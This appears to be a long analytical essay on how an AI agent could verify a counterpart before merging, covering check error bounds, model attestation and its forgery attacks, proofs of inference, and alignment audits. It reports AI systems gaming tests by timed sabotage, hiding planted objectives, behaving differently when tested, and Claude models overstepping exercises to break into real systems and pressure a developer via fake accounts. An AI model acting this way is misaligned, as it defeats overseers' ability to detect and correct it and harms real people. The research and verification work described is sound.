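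Let *p* be the share of counterparts that are honest. The false alarm rate, α, is the share of honest counterparts that the check wrongly rejects, and the miss rate, β, is the share of deceivers that it wrongly passes. An agent that always checks, and merges after every pass, gains *g* from the honest counterparts that pass, loses *L* to the deceivers that pass, and pays *c* every time. This is worthwhile only if

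*p*(1 − α)*g* − (1 − *p*)β*L* − *c* > 0

which puts a ceiling on the miss rate:

β < (*p*(1 − α)*g* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)*L*)

Suppose 90% of counterparts are honest, the check rejects 10% of the honest ones, and it costs a tenth of the gain. With *g* = 1, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, and the denominator is a tenth of the loss.

In a merger, an agent could plausibly lose 100 or even 1,000 times what it hopes to gain. For example, an agent that hands over everything to become 1% better off risks 100 times the gain it hopes for. The table compares the highest price worth paying for a perfect check in the trust game with the highest miss rate the unreliable check can have.

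| Loss, with a gain of 1 | Highest price of a perfect check | Highest miss rate of the unreliable check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.71% |

When the loss grows a hundredfold, the acceptable price barely changes, but the acceptable miss rate falls by a factor of 100. An agent with a great deal to lose can accept an expensive check as long as it is reliable.

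Making the check cheaper does little to relax the second limit. At a loss of 100, the share of deceivers the check could miss would rise from 7.1% to 8.1% if the check were free, and to 9% if it also had no false alarms. The share of counterparts that are honest matters far more. If 99% were honest, the check could miss 79% of deceivers, but if only half were, it could miss just 0.7%. A checking agent may have little idea what the honest share is, especially if it has never met anything like its counterpart before.

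Without any check, merging pays in the 90% case only if the loss is less than nine times the gain.

Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. Suppose a single check misses 20% of deceivers, which is above the 7.1% ceiling for a loss of 100. If the agent ran two such checks and required a pass on both, it would miss only 4%. It would also pay twice and reject 19% of honest counterparts, which lowers the ceiling to 5.3%, but 4% is still below that. If the same trick fools both checks, the second adds cost and false alarms without catching any more deceivers. An alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has objectives it does not disclose, would have to meet ceilings like these before an agent could rely on it in a merger.

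### When lying pays

So far the share of deceivers has been fixed. A counterpart may instead decide whether to deceive by comparing the payoffs. With the numbers from the first trust game, and a check before every deal, a deceiver gets 150 whenever the check misses it, while an honest counterpart gets 25 unless there is a false alarm. Lying pays if

150β > 25(1 − α)

With a false alarm rate of 10%, counterparts that care only about their payoff will be honest if the miss rate is below 15%. Above that, they will all lie, so the checking agent can no longer assume that 90% are honest.

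Alice's possible loss doesn't appear in this condition, but it matters indirectly because the betrayer takes what she loses. In the trust game, the betrayer gets her stake plus the whole profit, or *L* + 2*g*. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, the betrayer gets 102, so the miss rate must be below 0.9/102, or 0.88%, to deter lying. With a loss of 1,000, it must be below 0.09%. Both limits are about eight times stricter than those in the table.

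Penalizing deceivers who are caught would make a higher miss rate acceptable. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *F* if it is caught. It expects to lose by cheating if the miss rate is below 1/(1 + *G*/*F*), which is 10% when the gain is nine times the penalty. In the trust game, a caught deceiver loses only the deal. If each counterpart had to put down a deposit of 25, forfeited if it failed the check, the miss rate below which the check deters deception would rise from 15% to about 26%. Honest counterparts would also lose their deposit after a false alarm.

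False alarms create another difficulty in Avenhaus's model because they hurt the inspector too. An inspector who expected perfect honesty would rather not inspect, and the other side would then gain by cheating. The remedy that would help Alice also works here. If the inspector credibly announces in advance how strict its checks will be, it can choose a level at which the other side obeys the rules.

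### A miss rate that the counterpart controls

A counterpart that knows it may face tests can also change the miss rate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a company that runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant and, if it never writes sabotaged code during them, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%.

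If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a fixed 1% of its tasks, it would almost certainly fail. After a clean run, the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But suppose the assistant chooses its own rate of sabotage, *x*, and can't tell tests from real work. It wants to pass and also to do damage afterwards, so it maximises

(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *x*

The agent's best choice is *x* = 1/1,001. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time and, when it passes, plants about ten vulnerabilities in the 10,000 real tasks.

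Ten times as many tests would not catch more deceivers. The assistant would lower its rate of sabotage to about 1 in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time, but it would plant only about one vulnerability. So tests can limit the damage even when the miss rate stays far above the ceilings for a merger. *Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises a similar result from 2024, in which, given enough tests, a misaligned AI that cannot remember whether it has already been tested either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection.

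All of this assumes that the assistant cannot tell tests from real work. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that occasionally sees conclusive evidence of which situation it is in. If real work is likely to contain such evidence, the assistant's best plan can be to behave perfectly until the evidence appears. An assistant that follows this plan passes every test, so adding more tests makes no difference. If tests are instead the ones likely to contain such evidence, a task without it looks like real work. The assistant may then risk sabotage during a test, where the company can catch it.

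These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions. But a merger looks more like the case in which extra tests are useless, because the furniture maker's agent has strong evidence that the tests are over once it can move the importer's lorries and spend the importer's money.

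## Proving which model is running

An AI can copy itself, so it could give its counterpart a copy to inspect before a deal. In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, who study conflict between AIs, gave this as one reason for optimism about how very advanced AIs would get along. When a reader asked how the inspecting agent would know that the copy was genuine, they agreed that they might have overstated their case a bit. They knew of no paper in open-source game theory that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other agent's actual code. They had assumed that advanced AIs might solve the problem in ways humans can't foresee, but added that such AIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

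Customers of AI companies face a milder version of this problem. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by secretly running a smaller one, and users can't reliably tell from the answers, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference copy on coarse measures of tool use. Most methods for identifying a running model come from work on this commercial problem.

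### A fingerprint of the weights

A checking agent needs a short way to identify the exact model it inspected. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. The importer's agent can inspect a set of weights, compute the hash, and keep it as a fingerprint.

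Engineers usually split a very large file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the hashes in pairs until one is left. Anyone who holds that last hash can check a single piece without the rest of the file. With a million pieces, this takes about 20 extra hashes.

A fingerprint covers only the data used to compute it. The two Claude instances booking flights to different cities, for example, have the same weight fingerprint because only their prompts differ. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a fingerprint that also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing words at random. Fingerprints are also as strict as Tennenholtz's comparison of program texts, because a model trained for one more minute gets a new fingerprint even if it behaves the same.

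A fingerprint doesn't show what is running, so the checking agent also needs evidence from the machine itself.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which program or model a machine is running. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment. Other software on the machine can't read or alter it, and neither can the operating system.
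2. As a program loads into this area, the processor computes a hash of it.
3. The program hashes the weights and the prompt before using them, and adds the results to a report. This step is necessary because the processor measures only the software loaded at launch.
4. The processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The report includes a random number that the checking agent has just sent, so the counterpart can't reuse an old one.
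5. The checking agent follows a chain of certificates from that key to the chip maker's own root certificate, which confirms that a genuine chip signed the report.
6. It compares the hashes in the report with the fingerprint of the model it inspected, and with the hash of a program it has read and accepts.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so an AI server produces one report for its main processor and another for its graphics processors. In a merger, each agent would follow these steps to check the other.

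Hardware protection need not slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same Nvidia B200 machine with protection switched on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1–3% of their speed. Standard software lost 30–40% in some set-ups, mainly because each instruction sent to the graphics chip travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. Grouping a whole step's instructions into one package removed most of that loss. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, and they measured only speed and assumed that the security guarantee holds. *πCreds* (2026) reports that many companies already offer language models on such hardware.

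### Whom the agents have to trust

A valid signature shows that whoever made the report had the right key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the chip maker knows either that key or the secret behind it, so a dishonest chip maker could sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist. Both agents also have to trust the design. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of large generative models, assumes that Intel has implemented its processor and protection software correctly and Nvidia's graphics chip is trustworthy. Song adds that the agents must trust the maker's firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. He also notes that the method depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

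This is tolerable for a bank that rents a server and has no conflict with Intel, but it is harder for rivals to accept. If the furniture maker belonged to a group that designed its own chips, its agent's attestation would rest on the group's own word. A neutral chip maker would help only if both parties believed that it was neutral and that no government could force it to sign false reports. Two rival states might not agree on any such company.

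The importer's agent could insist that its counterpart move to chips the importer trusts. But the counterpart would then have to load its weights and secrets onto hardware that its rival might control. An agent that could design and make chips would raise the same difficulty even if its principal had never made any.

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 undermined

Chip makers design these protections mainly against hostile software. In autumn 2025, researchers published several practical attacks that require physical access to the machine. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap, one of these attacks, needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false reports for an older Intel system.

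The best known of these attacks, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), works on current server processors for a similar price. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then produce valid reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with an unprotected workload by presenting a report from a different computer. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for such attacks would cost around $170,000.

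Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope and expect users to trust whoever runs the data centre, but in a merger that may be the counterpart or its principal. If the importer's agent hopes to save $2 million by merging, the other side probably has enough at stake to spend $1,000 on a forgery. In the earlier example where a loss was 100 times the gain, an acceptable check could miss at most 7.1% of deceivers. Attestation might miss nearly all the deceivers who own their servers and have the necessary skills.

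Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't repair current processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix, and proposes proving who manages a machine instead. Each processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation can sign the identifiers of the machines in its guarded buildings. A checking agent then accepts a report only if it comes from one of these machines. Confirming this takes about five milliseconds. Intel already ships a similar scheme for its own chips.

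That would suit two agents that both rent space from a large cloud company. It wouldn't help if the furniture maker owned the building, because the furniture maker would be vouching for itself. The scheme depends on a trusted third party, which Dai also suggested for mergers, though he cautioned that there may not be one.

Physical security doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a software-only attack extracted the secret used to derive signing keys on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor.

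### Proofs of inference

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. A proof of inference is a file showing that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given reply, and it doesn't require trust in any chip maker. The counterpart records every intermediate result of the computation and encodes the record as polynomials, so that one false step makes the encoding wrong at almost every point. It then commits to the encoding with a hash, which determines the points it must reveal. The counterpart therefore can't know which points the checking agent will examine until it has fixed the whole record. The checking agent can examine those points without the weights.

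In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a single attempt to fake such a proof has a theoretical chance of success of about 1 in 10³¹, far below any limit a merger would require. Flaws in the software that makes or checks the proofs are a more realistic worry.

Proof times have fallen quickly. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that a 2,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of one) from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days to prove, after 23 days of preparation. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Much of that improvement comes from proving the whole reply together instead of token by token. Per weight and per token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than the system behind the older estimate.

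Anthropic published a system called FlashProve in the same month as Sable. The table combines Solberg's figures with two press reports, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
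| Proving time, compared with inference | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | about 19 MB per request |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | about 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| What one proof covers | every token of the reply, including random choices | by default, one token after up to 1,024 others |
| Keeps the weights secret | no | yes |

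The two multiples are not directly comparable. Solberg measured Sable against its own software for running the model, while Song says FlashProve's baseline is the time eight Nvidia H100 chips take to process a prompt with a serving program called vLLM.

At 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove 10 million tokens of negotiation for about $156, which is negligible compared with a saving of $2 million. But an agent that spends $100,000 a year on computing would pay more than $4 million to prove everything it does, compared with up to $3,000 extra for attestation. Proofs therefore suit a few decisive messages, such as the one that accepts the terms of the merger. ARIA similarly recommends secure hardware for low stakes, and cryptography for high stakes when the computation is small or the parties can bear the cost.

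Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also require the counterpart to change how it computes. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so the result depends on the order in which the machine adds numbers. A proof requires exact results, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests. A checking agent would have to inspect the whole-number version, because that version is the one that will act.

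Song tries to avoid this change by letting the model run as usual and proving only a random sample of its computation. If at least half the work is wrong, each sample has at most a one-in-two chance of missing the errors. The chance that 105 samples all miss them is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, which stays negligible even if a cheating provider can try 2⁶⁴ times. The default is three pools of 105 samples. Song acknowledges that this catches only large-scale cheating: a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times the proving work. A 10% limit is still too loose for a merger, because changing a few tokens in a payment order can send a fleet's whole budget to the wrong account.

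Another approach needs even less computation but gives up some mathematical certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a model's entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof for a model with 7 billion weights. The protocol assumes that different computations leave internal values distinct enough to tell apart. A customer might accept that assumption to catch a company serving a smaller model, but an agent about to give up all its resources would have reason to check how well the assumption holds against a counterpart trying to break it.

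### Recomputing a sample of the replies

A checking agent with its own trusted copy of the model can rerun the same prompt and compare the answers, but rounding differences usually prevent an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model given one prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Token-DiFR checks the counterpart's reply one token at a time. The two sides first agree on the random numbers the model will use to choose its tokens. The checking agent then feeds the prompt and the counterpart's finished reply into its own copy of the model to see which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model. Where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives, and the method scores how far the counterpart's token falls behind the copy's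 choice.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method could detect a model whose weights were stored in only 4 bits, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens from each version, the method ranked the altered model as more suspicious than the unaltered one over 99.9% of the time. The counterpart does no extra work, and the checking agent does less work than the counterpart did, because processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than writing it. Small changes are harder to detect if the two sides use different graphics chips. In one model, the normal differences between two chip types partly hid a slight increase in randomness.

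A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the same change. Methods of this kind don't show that the model wrote the text, because a counterpart could run the approved model over a message written by another model and send the resulting records, which would match perfectly.

Sampling is good at catching a counterpart that often uses the wrong model, but poor at catching one that does so once. Suppose the importer's agent recomputes one reply in ten and detects every substitution among those it checks. A counterpart that uses the wrong model for 26 replies has a 6.5% chance of escaping detection, compared with 90% if it does so for a single reply. To bring that 90% below the 7.1% ceiling, the importer's agent would have to recompute about 93% of all replies, or know beforehand which ones matter and recompute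 those.

The bigger obstacle is getting a trusted copy, because few agents would give their weights to a counterpart before a deal. The counterpart could keep them, run them or search them for weaknesses. ARIA suggests hardware in which two negotiating agents share private data that the machine is guaranteed to erase if the deal falls through. The importer's agent could recompute replies inside such a machine without keeping the weights. Both sides would then rely on the chip maker again, and also on whoever guards the building.

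### What a perfect identification leaves open

If the chips report accurately, the building is secure and every proof is valid, the importer's agent can establish exactly which weights and prompt its counterpart is running. This doesn't reveal the counterpart's objectives, but it does ensure that any audit the agent carries out examines the right model.

An attestation report describes the machine at launch, and a proof covers only replies that the counterpart has already given, so neither rules out a later change. The furniture maker's agent could restart tomorrow with different weights. Frequent new reports would reveal the switch, but possibly after the resources were gone. A stronger arrangement would keep the passwords to the merged accounts inside the protected area and release them only to a program with the agreed fingerprint, so that a counterpart that changed its weights would lose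 access to the money.

That arrangement would also block harmless improvements. If the counterpart retrains to handle a new type of lorry, its fingerprint changes as completely as if it had adopted a new goal, so someone has to inspect and approve every update. Freezing the weights would avoid these repeated inspections, but the agent's memory could still change.

Even if the program never changes, it may not be the one making the decisions. Song points out that a proof shows the counterpart has a valid computation, but not which chip ran it or what else was running. The furniture maker could use the approved model for all its correspondence with the importer while another system decides where the lorries go. To rule this out, the parties would have to build control systems for the lorries that obey only commands signed inside the protected area.

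Copies held elsewhere are even harder to check for, because all of these methods give evidence only about what is running on a particular machine. One reader of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's essay noted that a checking agent might have to track every copy, including offline copies set to start on a later date or signal. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them would prevent new copies but would not affect unencrypted copies that someone had already saved.

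To be confident that no stray copy exists, the parties would need the model to have been kept in protected hardware since the start of its training. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed penalty of 10–13%, which would be small enough to make this practical, but an agent whose weights have already been on an ordinary disk can't be given the same assurance.

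## Finding objectives through tests and interpretability

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has handed over its weights, and the importer's agent has confirmed they are genuine. The importer's agent can now run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, restart it with a blank memory, feed it any text, and record every number the network computes. It still has to work out the model's objectives, which is the aim of an alignment audit. Researchers have begun to measure how often such audits succeed. They plant a secret in a model, bring in investigators who don't know what it is, and count how many find it.

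### What an auditor can look at

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. The importer's agent can invent thousands of situations, such as a late delivery or an unmonitored budget, and see what the model does in each. With access to the weights, the agent can also run more unusual tests, because a language model works by continuing text. It can write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model finish it, which is called prefilling. It can also drop the conversation format and have the model continue a fragment of text, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation, which tends to produce text like the conversations the model was trained on.

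The auditor can also ask the model what its objectives are. This takes almost no effort, but the answer may be deliberately deceptive, or the model may be unable to report its objectives accurately.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this often shows why they chose an action. But this reasoning can be incomplete. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model recognised tests and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and didn't always put this into words.

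A fourth kind of evidence comes from activations, the numbers that the network computes while it reads and writes. Researchers have several ways to interpret them:

- A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to two sets of examples, such as activations from honest and dishonest replies. It then estimates which set a new case resembles. It can answer only the question it was fitted for.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each pattern of activations into a few features from a very long list. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that switch it on. The auditor doesn't need a question in advance, but gets a great many features to sort through.
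- An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

Finally, a search of the training data might turn up material that taught the model a hidden objective. A rival may be least willing to hand over this data, since it can include customer records and years of private correspondence.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known contest of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They planted an objective concerning reward models, the programs that grade a language model's replies during training. A model can learn to write replies that get high grades instead of replies that please the user.

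Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing 52 biases of such graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases. The model also exploited some of the biases it had seen only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever graders score highly, rather than just a list of habits. In a last round of training, it learned to conceal this aim.

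Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data all contributed. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

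The teams had to find the reason behind the odd behaviour, which is harder than noticing it. The importer's agent would have the same difficulty if it noticed that its counterpart kept choosing one fuel supplier. The choice could be a habit left over from training, a sound judgement about prices, or a sign that the counterpart is working for the supplier. Only the last is a reason to call off the merger.

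The contest was encouraging, but it provides little evidence about error rates. An audit method that misses half of all hidden objectives would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### An automated investigator and 56 targets

Contests between people are hard to repeat because afterwards everyone knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as necessary, and gave it many more targets.

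Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy always flatters the user. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third presents faked solutions to impossible programming problems as complete. A fourth gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally.

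The researchers planted each behaviour by training some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 fictional documents describing evaluations in which the assistant had shown it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, copies trained on documents confessed to their hidden behaviours in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and copies trained on conversations did so in reply to about 9%. The researchers therefore built an automated questioner to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the copies on the rewritten replies. A stronger form of this training, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, reduced the rates to about 2% and 1% while the hidden behaviours remained. A counterpart's denial is therefore weak evidence, because a modest amount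 of extra training can produce it.

Two ways of planting the behaviour and two strengths of concealment training, applied to 14 behaviours, make 56 models.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it questioned one target, with or without an extra tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 tool set-ups and ran each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 runs.

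| What the investigator had | Found the behaviour | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, text continuation or writing the user's messages | 34.5–35.0% | 65.0–65.5% |
| The same with a helper model: prefilling | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| The same with a helper model: the user's messages | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| The same with a helper model: text continuation | 58.0% | 42.0% |
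| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The three best set-ups did better because of the helper model, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all on the target, and returned the prompts with the replies. None of these three tools reads the target's activations, but they need more control over the input than most commercial services allow. An agent that holds the weights has that control.

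The remaining four set-ups, like honesty steering, work on the activations. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model's replies in some direction. One of the four steered the target towards the replies it gives after prefilling. The other three tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows what word the network would produce if it stopped partway through its computation.

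How much these tools helped depended on how the target had been trained. For copies that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, the investigator's success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9% with the five activation tools. For copies that had learned from conversations, it hardly changed. After the stronger concealment training, the investigator's success rate was on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

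How the models were trained affected the results more than which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all the set-ups, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles a future frontier model, and they warn against trusting a tool that has been tried on only one type. An agent checking another before a merger knows even less than these researchers did about how the other model acquired its goals.

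### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

A tool's success sometimes depended on a single clue. One target expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the features included AI governance and criticism of government, which gave it topics to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two helper-model tools.

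The model that praised Anthropic's researchers was even harder to catch by ordinary questioning, since it behaved normally with anyone else. The activation tools didn't help. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated staff of different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs in one group of models and 14 of 16 in the other.

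More often the evidence was there and the investigator failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues looked into why and describe three causes.

The investigator often did not use a good tool when it had one. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, the investigator never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it tended to start the target's reply with words the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

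Tools could also mislead the investigators. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an auditing agent that puts a model through prepared scenarios, many of them involving opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who had read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those who hadn't, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, investigators identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they identified a model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

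Steering towards honesty had a worse side effect. It often made targets confess to misconduct they hadn't committed. An importer's agent that relied on such confessions would turn away honest counterparts.

The last problem was interpreting the clues. In one target that faked its way past programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were close to the answer, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became wildly enthusiastic as conversations went on. The summaries described exactly this, but investigators attributed it to flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues say the difficulty is thinking of the right guess among countless possibilities, since checking a guess is fairly easy.

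Some of this will improve as investigators become more capable. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and they expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. The counterpart will probably also be more capable than Llama 3.3.

### Audits of frontier models

Any goals in the models that companies release arose during ordinary training, rather than being planted by researchers. Audits of these models are closer to what a merger would involve, but auditors can't calculate a success rate because they have no known correct answers to check their findings against.

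Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment and partly on the claim that the models probably can't do much in secret. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may be better at concealment than Anthropic believes, or may recognise tests more often.

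METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

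An agent's limited ability is a poor reason for confidence in a merger. A model may be too weak to take over a company's computers unnoticed, but the furniture maker's agent wouldn't need to break into anything, because the importer's agent would be handing it the lorries. The checking agent therefore has to rely on the audit itself, which is the part METR trusted least. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had already questioned the sensitivity of the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and might be weakened by the model recognising tests.

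Later in the year, there was more serious misbehaviour that a check could miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

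A behaviour that appears in nine of 43 runs is easy to catch with the right test, since twelve independent runs would miss it only about 6% of the time. The hard part is thinking of the test beforehand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises they had been told were simulations. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

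Even finding the incidents afterwards took more than one attempt. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could search for incidents because it had the transcripts, but a checking agent with only its counterpart's weights would have to invent situations in which the counterpart might misbehave.

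### Models that recognise tests

A test shows how a model behaves in real use only if the model would behave the same way when tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. A model's activations can also reveal that it has recognized a test without saying so, and Anthropic now routinely checks for this in its newest models.

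An investigator uses interpretability tools to search the transcript of an audit conversation for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that this recognition appears to be connected to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

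These numbers come from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card contains little or no information about how recognising an evaluation changes the model's behaviour, in direction or size. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

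Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, which can hide bad objectives from an audit. They may also behave worse, which is more or less what happened in the four break-ins. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, and they discounted signs that it was. A model that is reckless in what it takes for a game might be careful with real lorries, and an audit would then reject a counterpart that could have been trusted.

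XenoSpectrum reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly says that it is hard to tell from published scores whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

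An auditor that holds the weights can use steering to make the model act as though it were in real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model trained to behave differently when tested. The auditor can also use the model's activations to judge whether a bad action was a mistake. When Mythos 5 did something reckless or destructive for a user, Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model was aware it was doing something it shouldn't. In both cases the researchers knew what to look for, whereas the importer's agent would first have to work out what its counterpart might be hiding.

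### How the success rates compare with a merger's needs

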